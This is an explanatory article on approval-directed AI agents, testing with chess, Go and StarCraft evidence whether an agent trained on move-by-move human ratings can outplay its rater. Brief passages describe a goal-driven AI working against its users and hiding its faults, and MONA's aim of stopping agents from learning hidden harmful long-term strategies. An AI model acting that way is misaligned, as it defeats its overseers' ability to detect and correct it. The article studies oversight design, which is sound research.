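# Can strong play emerge from move-by-move human approval? Evidence from chess, Go and other games

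## What is an approval-based agent, and why test it on games?

An approval-based agent is a program that chooses its actions one at a time. It predicts how highly a human would rate each available action, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Nobody tells it the goal, so in chess it would learn only which moves a particular person rates highly, not that the object is to checkmate the king. Developers train most of the strongest game-playing programs by rewarding them for winning and letting them learn how to evaluate moves.

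Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-based agents in a December 2014 essay. In the essay, a human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. At every step, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Hugh has a few hours to rate each action from 0 to 1. A group of people or another program could do the rating instead of Hugh.

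Christiano wanted an alternative to machines that pursue goals. He argued that a machine with a badly specified goal may end up working against its users and hiding its faults, whereas a fault in the approval scheme tends to produce a machine that is merely useless. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur's behavior becomes careless too, and Hugh soon notices.

The same essay uses chess to illustrate a drawback of this approach. Ideally Arthur would make moves that are actually good, but he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano concluded that the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability limits the quality of the decisions, since an action goes ahead only if it looks good to both. A weak Arthur mispredicts Hugh's ratings and plays worse than Hugh would wish. An Arthur who predicts every rating exactly does no more than carry out Hugh's instructions. Rohin Shah wrote in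 the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that an agent that plays the moves Hugh most approves of probably still loses to Garry Kasparov.

Rejecting proposals that humans don't understand has consequences beyond lost chess games. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. The human can approve the design and wait for the consequences, or refuse it, but routinely refusing such proposals rules out a large part of what the AI could do. A chess rater faces much the same choice when he does not understand a move.

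The claim about the lesser ability is less definite than it looks, because Hugh's ability depends on how long he has to think. He plays worse with three minutes on his clock than with an afternoon for each move. Shah found the scheme attractive in practice because Hugh can deliberate at length when he rates moves, and training then uses his ratings to produce an agent that acts fast. Such an Arthur might beat Hugh at the board without ever exceeding Hugh's considered judgement. Christiano also hoped to strengthen rater and agent together, in small steps.

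### One position, three training signals

A position from the Two Knights Defence, a centuries-old chess opening, shows how approval differs from the other things a program can learn from. White's knight attacks f7, a square that only the black king defends. White has also just captured a pawn on d5, and the capturing pawn now attacks one of Black's knights. Black can recapture with the other knight (Nxd5 in chess notation). This looks natural and restores the balance of material, but it lets White sacrifice a knight on f7 to draw the black king into the open. Black can instead move the attacked knight to the edge of the board (Na5), where it attacks White's bishop. Opening manuals recommend this move, even though it leaves Black a pawn down and breaks the beginner's rule that knights belong near the centre.

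Suppose that in a recorded game Black took the pawn back with Nxd5. A program that learns by imitation would make that move more probable in this position and in others like it. The record contains only the move Black played, not what Black thought of Na5 or the thirty or so other legal moves. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a family of imitation engines called Maia-3 on fast games from the chess site Lichess, supplying the players' ratings along with each position. The largest engine predicts the human's move in 57.1% of test positions. This percentage, called move-matching accuracy, measures how closely the engine's choices match people's, not how well it plays.

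Approval training needs a person to judge the moves themselves. A rater might give Nxd5 a 0.7, Na5 a 0.4, and a move that abandons the attacked knight a 0.05. The program learns to predict these ratings and plays the move with the highest prediction. With this rater it takes the pawn back, just as the imitator does. But if the rater first spends an hour studying the knight sacrifice, she may well rate Na5 above Nxd5, and the program would then learn to play Na5. Christiano's later post *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a procedure that a programmer could implement today. The agent usually acts without review, but occasionally a human operator scores a proposed action, with help from automated assistants if she wants it. Training pushes the agent towards the actions that would score best under review.

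Outcome training scores moves by the result of the game, without using human opinions. If Black plays on and loses on move 25, the loss counts against every move Black made, including the good ones, so the program learns very little from a single game. Over many thousands of games, which the program usually plays against itself, the average results begin to show which of the two knight moves is better. If Na5 does better, the program will come to play it whether or not people approve of it.

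The training signal matters more here than the network design. Monroe and colleagues used the same design for Maia-3 and for Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Maia-3 learned from human games, and Leela learned from games an engine had played against itself.

Two terms from machine learning make the contrast sharper. A policy is a rule that gives the move, or the probability of each move, in every position; "take the pawn back 80% of the time, go to the edge 15%" would be one line of a policy. An action value is the result to expect from playing a given move now and following a stated policy afterwards. If s is the position, a the move and π the policy, then

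Q^π(s, a) = expected result of playing a in s and following π from then on,

with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The policy in that definition does real work. Between beginners Nxd5 may have a perfectly respectable action value, because White often overlooks the sacrifice or botches the attack. Between masters its value is lower. Anyone who rates a move has some continuation in mind, whether or not he could state it. If Hugh's ratings were accurate action values for his own later play, a standard proof shows that picking the highest-rated move every time would give play at least as good as his, and often better.

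The rating scale also matters. Christiano's rule is that Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. The simplest scheme gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest. In Christiano's example of how this goes wrong, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. Driving across is then 99% likely to be rated 1, so Arthur drives.

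The same thing can happen in chess. Arthur might think a sacrifice is 60% likely to be the best move. It wins 90% of the time if it is sound, but only 5% if it is unsound. A quiet alternative wins 75% of the time either way. Under all-or-nothing ratings, the sacrifice has an expected rating of 0.6 and the quiet move 0.4, so Arthur plays the sacrifice. If Hugh instead rated moves by their chance of winning, the sacrifice would have an expected rating of 0.56 and the quiet move 0.75, so Arthur would play the quiet move.

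### How to measure a move and a player

An engine is a program built to play as strongly as possible, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero in chess and KataGo in the board game Go. Engines rely on search, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. According to its documentation, Stockfish tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, evaluates each resulting position numerically, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the best reply. Then it goes one half-move deeper and repeats. Finding a forced checkmate in five moves this way requires a depth of nine half-moves. Even a fast computer couldn't feasibly examine every continuation to a depth of eight or ten, so Stockfish discards most branches early. At a depth of 50, version 15.1 considered about one and a half moves per turn on average, out of the twenty to forty usually available.

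Engines traditionally report their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which make a poor measure of how bad a mistake was. A player who drops three pawns' worth of advantage from an equal position is in serious trouble. One who drops as much from an overwhelming position still wins. Researchers therefore often convert evaluations into chances of winning. A question on the Lichess forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the site's formula:

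win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1),

where c is the evaluation in centipawns. A fall from 0 to −300 takes a player from 50% to about 25%. A fall from +900 to +600 takes a player from 96.5% to about 90%. The win-probability loss of a move is this kind of drop, measured from the engine's best move to the move chosen. If an engine put Na5 at 0 and Nxd5 at −100, taking the pawn back would cost about 9 percentage points.

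These percentages depend on the formula. Lichess's formula gives 59% for a one-pawn advantage. On Stockfish's own scale, a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of Stockfish, with nearly all the other games ending in draws. Losses computed on different scales therefore can't be compared directly.

Human judges have an older notation, the symbols that annotators attach to moves in published games: ?? for a blunder, ? for a mistake, ?! for a dubious move, !? for an interesting one, ! for a good one and !! for a brilliant one. Many annotators would put ?! or ? after Nxd5. These marks are perhaps the nearest thing chess has to Hugh's ratings after long thought, since annotators write them after the game and without a clock. Websites now print similar labels, but they compute them from engine evaluations, so those labels involve no human approval. When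 people judge the moves themselves, researchers can calculate engine agreement, the share of positions in which a person's choice or verdict matches the engine's.

For whole players the standard measure is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength in which only differences have meaning. By the formula in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten times the odds of winning. In general player A's expected score against player B is

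1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

which gives 91% for a lead of 400 points, 76% for 200 and 57% for 50.

Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, according to Monroe and colleagues, though the numbers vary between populations of players. As a rule of thumb, an ordinary club player is rated about 1500 to 1900, and a master about 2200 or more. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen at 2804 in December on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind.

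Engines are far stronger than all of them, but nobody can say exactly by how much. In May, CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that plays engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. This scale does not match FIDE's, because the engines on the list have played one another and not people. If it did, Carlsen could expect about one point from 300 games. An engine's rating also depends on the pool of opponents and the rules. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) listed Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting pieces and at 4093 in another. Stockfish's developers (2026) have since released version 19, which gained up to 44 points over version 18 in their tests. They consider it almost impossible to rate Stockfish on the human scale, because a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of wins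 and draws.

### What games can settle

That margin is a large part of why games suit the question. Outside games, it is often hard to find out whether an action that a person approved of was good, because the only available judges are other people with the same blind spots. In chess, an engine much stronger than any human can check the verdict of a club player or a world champion. Stockfish discards so many branches that it misses some short checkmates a cruder program would find, but it is still a nearly objective judge of human errors.

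Games are also convenient in other ways. Moves are discrete, and there are few enough of them that a rater could in principle score every one. The rules determine who has won. Data is plentiful, with ChessBase advertising access to 6 billion games from Lichess alone. Most important for this purpose, the rater and the agent can play the same game, so their playing strength can be measured on the same scale.

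If the raters play at a strength of 1600, an approval-based agent could play below, at about, or above that level. Weaker play would mean that some of the raters' skill is lost when their judgements are turned into moves, for instance because the program predicts the ratings badly, or because moves that look sensible individually don't add up to a plan. Play at their level would make the agent an inexpensive copy of the raters that can play without rest. Stronger play would mean that people's ratings of moves contain more information about good chess than their own games do.

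Christiano's claim rules out the last possibility, at least if "Hugh's ability" means Hugh's ability to judge. The claim concerns a capability ceiling, the greatest playing strength an agent can reach from a training signal, however much data it has. One weak agent is therefore little evidence about the ceiling, since it may just need more data or a bigger network. Small differences in strength also take many games to detect. An agent 50 Elo points stronger than its raters should score 57% against them, but an agent no stronger than they are could easily get that score by luck over a hundred games.

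The greatest practical difficulty is that databases record the moves people played, but hardly anyone has recorded ratings of every move in a position. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from engines that imitate human moves, which is only a stand-in for learning from approval. People can often judge moves they would not find. A club player may overlook a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in three, but can confirm it within a minute once somebody points it out. An approval-based agent could learn the sacrifice from that player's ratings, whereas an imitator trained on the player's games learns to overlook it. The Alignment Newsletter reported that a research programme at DeepMind, the AI company, was motivated by a similar hope that training on human evaluations can lead to superhuman performance in tasks where evaluating is easier than demonstrating. However, the people in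 that programme evaluate outcomes, while a chess rater has to judge a move before its consequences appear.

An imitation engine can also overstate how well approval would work, because a player may make a good move out of habit but talk himself out of it when asked to rate it. On balance, though, the engine's strength is probably a low estimate of what the same people's approval could produce, particularly if they have time to think.

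## Can an agent that only seeks high ratings outplay its rater in theory?

In theory, an agent that only seeks high ratings can outplay its rater. If the ratings are accurate, an agent that always plays the move its rater values most will do at least as well as the rater, and often better. People don't always play the move they would rate highest, because they run short of time, follow a habit or feel like trying something. An agent that sticks to the ratings avoids those lapses, but it also misses strong moves whose point the rater doesn't see.

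*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Rohin Shah as senior author, proves a version of this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent is myopic because training never rewards an action for what happens later. An overseer supplies the foresight by estimating how useful each action will be, without waiting to see the outcome. The paper is mainly about preventing agents from learning harmful long-term strategies that people can't detect, but its appendix contains two theorems about performance that carry over to games.

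### What the theorems guarantee

A MONA agent picks the action with the largest value of

r(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the reward the action earns immediately and r^A is the overseer's approval. Chess gives no reward until the game is over, so for every move except the last, approval is all the agent has to go on. Now suppose that the approval for a move equals the expected result if some policy π takes over afterwards:

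r^A(s, a) = E[V^π(s′)].

Here s′ is the position at the agent's next turn, and V^π(s′) is the expected result if π plays on from there. The sum r(s, a) is then the action value Q^π(s, a), and the agent always chooses the move with the highest action value under π.

In Theorem C.3, π is an optimal policy, and the agent then plays optimally too. The ratings already take perfect play afterwards into account, so the highest-rated move gives nothing away. An identity in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) makes this precise. With stars for optimal play,

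V\*(s₀) − V^agent(s₀) = Σ_t E[V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)].

The left side is how far the agent falls short of perfect play from the starting position s₀. The right side adds up how much each of its moves loses compared with the best move, averaged over the positions the agent itself reaches. If no move loses anything, the agent plays perfectly. This is reassuring about the method but of little use with human raters, since nobody can rate chess moves accurately enough to ensure perfect play.

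Theorem C.4 is more relevant. It takes π to be the rater's own policy, so each rating is the result the rater would get by making the move and then playing on himself. In that case

V^agent(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every position s.

Farquhar and colleagues derive this from the policy improvement theorem, a textbook result whose proof needs little more than the fact that an average can't exceed its largest member. In any position, the rater's expected result is the average of his action values, weighted by how often he plays each move:

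V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a).

The highest-rated move is therefore worth at least V^π(s). If the agent plays that move and the rater plays the rest of the game, the expected result is at least as good as if the rater had played throughout.

The agent could also play a second move before the rater takes over. After the opponent replies, the rater would expect a result of V^π(s′) from the new position s′. By the same argument, the highest-rated move there is worth at least V^π(s′), so the agent does no worse by playing two moves than by playing one. The same holds for each later move. Because the rules force every game of chess to end eventually, the agent can play the whole game this way without lowering the expected result.

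The agent gains whenever it reaches a position where the rater would sometimes play a move that is worth less than another by his own action values. A rater who never did this in any position would already play perfectly against that opponent. So the agent can improve on any imperfect rater, though possibly only in positions that don't come up.

The ratings don't need to be exact, as long as the best move gets the highest one. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, argues that a program should learn to rank its actions. The program doesn't need precise values to act well, but a single recommended action gives it too little information about the alternatives. The paper uses annotated chess games as an example. A move marked !! may be the only one that saves a player from disaster and still leave him worse off, so the mark doesn't measure how good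 the resulting position is. This isn't a problem for an approval-based agent, which only compares moves available in the same position.

### An example with three moves

Suppose a rater chooses between three moves, A, B and C. C is strong, but only with a follow-up that he would miss. After A or B, he would play as well as anyone could.

| Move | How often he plays it | Winning chance if he plays on | Winning chance with best play |
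|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 20% | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A program that reproduces his choices in the same proportions, and then plays on as he would, scores

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.535,

which is also what the rater scores. A program that always copies his commonest move plays A and scores 0.55. The approval-based agent plays B and scores 0.60. Successful outcome training leads to C and a score of 0.90.

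Copying the most common move helps here because it eliminates C, which is a bad move for this player. Copying would hurt if he played C half the time, A 30% of the time and B 20%. He would then score 0.485, and a program that copied his most common move would score only 0.40. The approval-based agent would still play B and score 0.60, because its choice doesn't depend on how often he plays each move.

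The rise from 0.55 to 0.60 comes from the rater's habit of playing A even though he thinks B is better. He may have learned A years ago. A program trained on his games would have trouble discovering that he prefers B, but his ratings show it directly. Farquhar and colleagues call imitation a "0-step" improvement on the expert and their own method a one-step improvement.

An agent that only seeks high ratings can't gain the remaining 0.30 because the ratings forecast the rater's own results, and 0.40 is the correct forecast for C. Outcome training doesn't use that forecast. The program tries C with many different continuations and eventually finds the right one, and C's average result starts to rise.

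The approval-based agent might be able to play the follow-up. If the rater would recognise it on the board, he would rate it highly in the position after C, and the agent would choose it. But the agent never plays C, because C is rated as if the rater, not the agent, would play the rest of the game. If C were rated again based on the agent's own later play, its rating would be 0.90, which is why repeating the improvement step can help.

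### Is the rater's ability a limit?

Christiano claimed that the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the quality of the decisions. The example refutes this if Hugh's ability means how well he plays, because the agent scores 0.60 and the rater only 0.535. But it is consistent with the claim if his ability means how well he judges a single move, since the agent plays only the moves he rates highest and passes over C because he does.

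Christiano was probably thinking of Hugh's judgement. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of Christiano's essay, lists several ways for Hugh to judge better than he could act. He can take longer over each decision and use powerful computers, assistants or hindsight. He could also rate smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which variations to examine, instead of its final moves. Christiano thought the resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh. The gain in Theorem C.4, however, requires only the same person with the same knowledge, and an agent that applies his opinions more consistently than he does.

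Over a whole game, that consistency can be worth a lot. The performance difference lemma, which Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, take as the starting point for a learning algorithm, gives the total:

V^agent(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σ_t E[Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t)].

The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses one number for each of the agent's moves: the result the rater could expect if he took over just before it. Each term in the sum is the average change from one of these numbers to the next. When the terms are added, the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving the final result minus the rater's expectation at the start.

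Suppose the rater scores 50% against some opponent, and the agent always plays the move the rater would rate highest. Suppose also that, in the positions the agent reaches, the moves the rater would actually play lower his expected score by an average of one percentage point per move compared with his top-rated moves. Over 30 moves the agent gains 30 points and scores 80%. By the Elo formula that is a difference of about 240 points, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master.

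### When the agent has to guess the ratings

The argument so far assumes that the agent knows every rating exactly. In practice it must predict them, so the rating scale affects its choices. In Christiano's bridge example, all-or-nothing ratings led Arthur to cross despite a 1% chance that the bridge would collapse.

Graded ratings help only if the grades reflect the stakes. Suppose Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for one that ends in the river, and 0.95 for a detour. Arthur still drives across, because crossing has an expected rating of 0.99. To stop him, Hugh would have to rate the detour above 0.99.

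Arbital's version of the essay has two remedies. Hugh can give a very bad rating to a crossing that goes wrong and only a small penalty for too much caution. Or he can rate Arthur's choice based on the information Arthur had, so that driving across earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano recommends doing both, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking.

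Rating moves is easier in chess. The worst possible outcome of a game is a loss, so a rater who estimates winning chances is already using the right scale. The six annotation symbols are less precise. They distinguish a blunder from a dubious move but don't show whether the blunder lowers the winning chances by 30 percentage points or 90, which an uncertain agent would need to know.

### What inaccurate ratings cost

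Theorem C.4 requires an accurate rating for every legal move, including those a player would never consider. With about 30 legal moves in a position and 40 moves in a game, that is roughly 1,200 ratings per game. A program would have to predict nearly all of them from a much smaller sample, and training on predicted ratings can work badly. When Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced exact ratings with learned ones in a small simulated world, the agent behaved as intended 11.9% of the time instead of 99.9%, probably mostly because the training runs were so short.

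Small rating errors can add up over a game. If every rating is within ε of the true action value, the agent may choose a move up to 2ε worse than the best one, because the rater may overrate the chosen move by ε and underrate the best move by ε. By the performance difference lemma, such errors can lower the agent's expected result by up to 2εT over T moves. With ratings accurate to one percentage point and a game of 40 moves, the loss could be as much as 80 percentage points, enough to turn a likely win into a likely loss.

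This is a worst case, and real errors won't all favour worse moves. The agent still outplays the rater if its greater consistency gains it more than 2ε per move. But for the rater who gave away one percentage point per move, the lemma guarantees an improvement only if the ratings are accurate to within half a point, and few people could claim to tell a 55% position from a 55.5% one.

Ratings also have to be consistent from one move to the next. A rater might study C for an hour, see the follow-up and raise his rating to 0.90, so the agent plays C. If he is in a hurry on the next move and gives the follow-up a low rating, the agent plays something else and is left in a game worth 0.40, less than the rater would have scored without help. Looking slightly further ahead can also lower an agent's score, even when every number is correct. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in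 which an agent that looks only at its next reward ends up with 91 points, while one that adds up its next two rewards gets −91.

Errors are also likely to be larger in unfamiliar positions. Researchers know this problem best from programs that copy an expert. Suppose such a program makes a bad move 1% of the time in familiar positions. If it recovers each time, it makes an average of 0.4 bad moves in a 40-move game. If its first bad move leads to positions unlike any in its training data, and every move after that is also bad, the average rises to about seven.

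Such compounding can be avoided. Viano and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and others, who showed that copying from records works as well as asking the expert along the way when the program can represent the expert's policy accurately. Viano and colleagues studied the case where it can't, for instance because its network is too small. They proved that the program can still match the expert if it can represent the expert's action values and can ask what the expert would do in the positions the program itself reaches. Representing the action values isn't generally enough if the program has only recorded games. In simulated tasks, their algorithm beat the alternatives they tested, and its lead was largest when the program's network was much smaller than the expert's.

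Their expert demonstrates actions instead of rating them. An older algorithm, AggreVaTe, comes closer to approval, because the program acts for itself and learns the expert's values for its actions. In both cases the feedback covers the program's own positions. An approval-based agent particularly needs such feedback, because it outplays its rater only by playing differently. In the example, the rater chooses B in 30% of games and the agent chooses it every time, so the agent depends heavily on ratings from positions that the rater reaches less often. *Muesli* (2021), which presents a method for training game-playing programs, gives the same warning mathematically, showing that a new policy can do worse than the old one if it more often visits a position in which it had no training.

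### Why the top-rated move is probably overrated

Even when ratings are right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to come first if its rating happens to err upwards. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

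If a position has 30 equally good moves and the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest error is on average 2.04 standard deviations above zero, according to *Expected values of normal order statistics*. An agent that picks the highest-rated move therefore overrates it by about 0.10 on average. A human who compares just two moves, with errors of the same size, overrates the chosen move by only 0.03.

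If the moves are equally good, this overrating distorts the agent's forecasts but doesn't harm its play. But when one move is slightly better than the others, the agent may miss it. Suppose one move is worth 0.60 and the other 29 are worth 0.50. The highest-rated of those 29 will also have a rating of about 0.60, so the agent picks the best move only about half the time. If the best move is worth 0.70, the agent picks it about 96% of the time. The overrating also shrinks as the moves' true values get farther apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern remained.

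Strange moves make this worse, because people are less sure how to rate them. Suppose that 25 of the 30 equally good moves are ordinary, with typical rating errors of 0.02, and five are bizarre, with typical errors of 0.10. The highest-rated ordinary move will be overrated by about 0.04, and the highest-rated bizarre one by about 0.12. The agent will usually play one of the bizarre moves, just because the rater didn't understand it. A sensible designer would pull uncertain ratings towards the average for similar moves. This helps when some ratings are noisier than others, but if all are equally noisy and the moves are otherwise alike, it leaves their order unchanged.

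### When the opponent changes

The theorem also treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment that cannot adapt. But an action's value depends on the opponent. Suppose the rater formed his opinions at a club where nobody knows how to answer B. Against a stronger opponent, A might be worth 0.50, B 0.35 and C 0.30. The rater, mixing his moves as before, would score 0.415, while the agent would score only 0.35 because it would play B every time.

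An opponent can also learn. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the rater chooses at random against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The rater scores 50%. The most valuable action is paper, which scores 62.5%, so the agent always plays paper. Once the opponent notices, he switches to scissors and wins every round.

Chess has no hidden simultaneous choices, so a perfect player wouldn't need to be unpredictable, but unpredictability helps an imperfect one. If the agent plays a match against its own rater, and the ratings accurately forecast the rater's games against himself, then by Theorem C.4 the agent should score at least half the points, averaged over the two colours, as long as the rater plays as he always has. But an agent with fixed ratings and no randomness answers the same moves in the same way, so once the rater has beaten it,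 he can repeat the winning game as often as he likes.

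## How strong are programs that copy human moves?

Programs that copy amateurs tend to play slightly better than the amateurs, while programs that copy experts usually play worse. An amateur's mistakes are partly random, so a program that always plays the most common move avoids many of them. An expert's best moves often depend on calculation, which is hard for a program to reproduce from the look of the position alone. An approval-based agent would probably predict human ratings with the same kind of network, so it could have the same problem.

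### How an imitation engine learns and plays

The training data for an imitation engine is a long list of positions, each paired with the move a human played. The network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move. If s is the position and a the human's move, training adjusts the network to make the average of

−log p(a | s)

as small as possible. This penalty is the negative log-likelihood. A network that gave the human's move a probability of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30.

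The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people play each move. Suppose that in the Two Knights position 70% of players take the pawn back with Nxd5, 25% move the knight to the edge with Na5, and 5% play something else. A perfectly trained network returns exactly those percentages. Na5 is the better move, but the network gives it no extra probability because the penalty doesn't depend on how the games ended. Many imitation engines are also trained to predict the winner, but that prediction needn't affect which move they play.

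The program can either draw a move at random according to these probabilities or always play the most probable one, in which case it never plays Na5. Researchers find its Elo rating by playing it against opponents of known strength. A fair test of copying requires the program to play without search. A program that searches rejects some moves because of where they lead, so some of its strength comes from the search and not from the people it copied.

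### Copies of strong Go players

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap. Its training began with imitation, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the amateur scale. On positions kept out of training, the network predicted the player's move 57.0% of the time, with typically about 250 legal moves to choose from.

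Such accuracy doesn't imply expert play. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) had already trained a network that predicted 55% of expert moves, as many as a 6-dan human could. But according to Silver and colleagues, that network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a search program ranked 2 dan. By the Elo formula, the network was about 360 points weaker than Pachi. Silver and colleagues equate one dan rank with roughly 230 points, which puts the network more than one rank below 2 dan.

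Two match results suggest that AlphaGo's imitation network was about as strong as the Go program Pachi or slightly stronger, perhaps 2 or 3 dan. Silver and colleagues trained a copy of the network for a day on the results of games against earlier versions of itself. Playing without search, the retrained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original and 85% against Pachi. The weakest players the original had learned from were 6 dan, and a player who is three ranks stronger than an opponent wins about 98% of their games. The estimate is rough because a program that does well against one opponent may do badly against another of the same rating.

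The retrained network had the same structure as the original and started from the same settings, so its improvement came from the new training signal.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made a more direct comparison using AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. They trained two networks of identical design, one on the KGS games and the other only on games it played against itself, starting with random moves. The human-trained network reached 60.4% accuracy on KGS moves and also predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-trained network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

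Both networks played with search in this comparison. The search used each network's estimate of who was winning as well as its suggested moves, so the result doesn't isolate the quality of the moves. But a larger self-trained network also played without search, choosing its most probable move, and earned a rating of 3,055. The AlphaGo program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used search, was rated 3,144 on the same scale. So a network can play extremely well without looking ahead if it has learned from good enough examples.

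KataGo now comes with a human-imitation network that predicts the moves of Go amateurs of a chosen rank or professionals of a chosen era. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, measured its accuracy at 52.3% for amateurs of 5 to 6 dan and 55.5% for professionals in 2025. Carlson tested only its predictions, not its playing strength.

A program that copied strong players did rather better in StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind first trained an agent, AlphaStar, to imitate people. This version ranked above 84% of human players. Most of its training games came from the top 22% of players, so it ranked within the group it had learned from, but probably in the weaker half. After further training on wins and losses, AlphaStar ranked above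 99.8% of players.

### The Maia engines

Copying has a longer record in chess, where Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues used these games to train nine networks called Maia, one for each hundred-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games between players in its band. The networks were based on Leela's design but chose their moves without search. Even a small amount of search lowered their accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

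At its best, Maia matched 52.9% of human moves, compared with 46.0% for the best-matching version of Leela in the study and 41.1% for that of Stockfish. Each Maia model was most accurate for players near the rating band it was trained on, whereas a given version of Leela matched weak and strong players about equally well.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that 12 million self-play games are also enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000. Training on the same number of human games produces a convincing imitation of a club player. Leela's games are more informative examples, though, because Leela runs a search before choosing each move.

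The paper concentrates on prediction. In their announcement, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say that each version is stronger than the players it learned from, but they give no figures. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Three versions play as bots on Lichess, where their current ratings are public, but those ratings depend on who chooses to play them and are not a controlled measurement.

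Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that many players share. Random blunders would be impossible to predict, according to a University of Toronto page about the project, but when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. If most players at some level fall for the same trap, a program that plays their most common move will fall for it every time.

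*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games and given both players' ratings along with each position. Someone who wants a stronger or weaker opponent can change the rating instead of loading another network. Changing the player's own rating alters the predicted move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating in at most 6%. A beginner and a strong amateur would therefore often make the same move, and the difference in their results comes from the remaining positions.

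Raising Maia-2's rating setting made the correct move steadily more likely in only about 27% of the test positions, compared with about 1% for the nine original Maia networks. Tang and colleagues also tested how much people liked playing Maia-2. Opponents asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time, against 40.3% for the original Maia. Their main results don't include a playing strength for Maia-2.

Monroe and colleagues published Maia-3 in May 2026. They trained it on fast Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Ordinary players vastly outnumber very weak and very strong ones on the site, so they sampled the games to give each level about equal weight. They compared all three generations of Maia on the same 884,049 positions from fast games. The original Maia, using whichever of its networks was closest to the player's rating, matched 51.6% of the players' moves. Maia-2 matched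 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%.

The test suited Maia-3 better than Maia-2, which was trained on slower games. Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, while Maia-2 receives only the current one. In a small version of Maia-3, adding those seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. The earlier moves make a player's next move easier to predict because they show what kind of plan he has or how careless he is, but they don't make that move any better.

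Monroe and colleagues don't report Maia-3's playing strength, but they do report a rating of 2374, without search, for a larger network of the same design that learned from Leela's games against itself. They set the scale using another program's published rating, not games against people, so the number isn't comparable with a Lichess or FIDE rating. They describe an earlier project as reaching grandmaster level, and its largest network scored 2299 on the same scale. A network of Maia-3's design can evidently play much better than the club players Maia-3 usually imitates.

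### Asking for a player who doesn't exist

Maia-3 accepts any rating up to 5000, but its training gives it little basis for predicting the moves of a superhuman player rated 3500. All training games with an average rating above 2600 shared a single band, which received no more weight than any other hundred-point band. The network therefore had almost no way to learn how players rated 2700 and 3200 differ.

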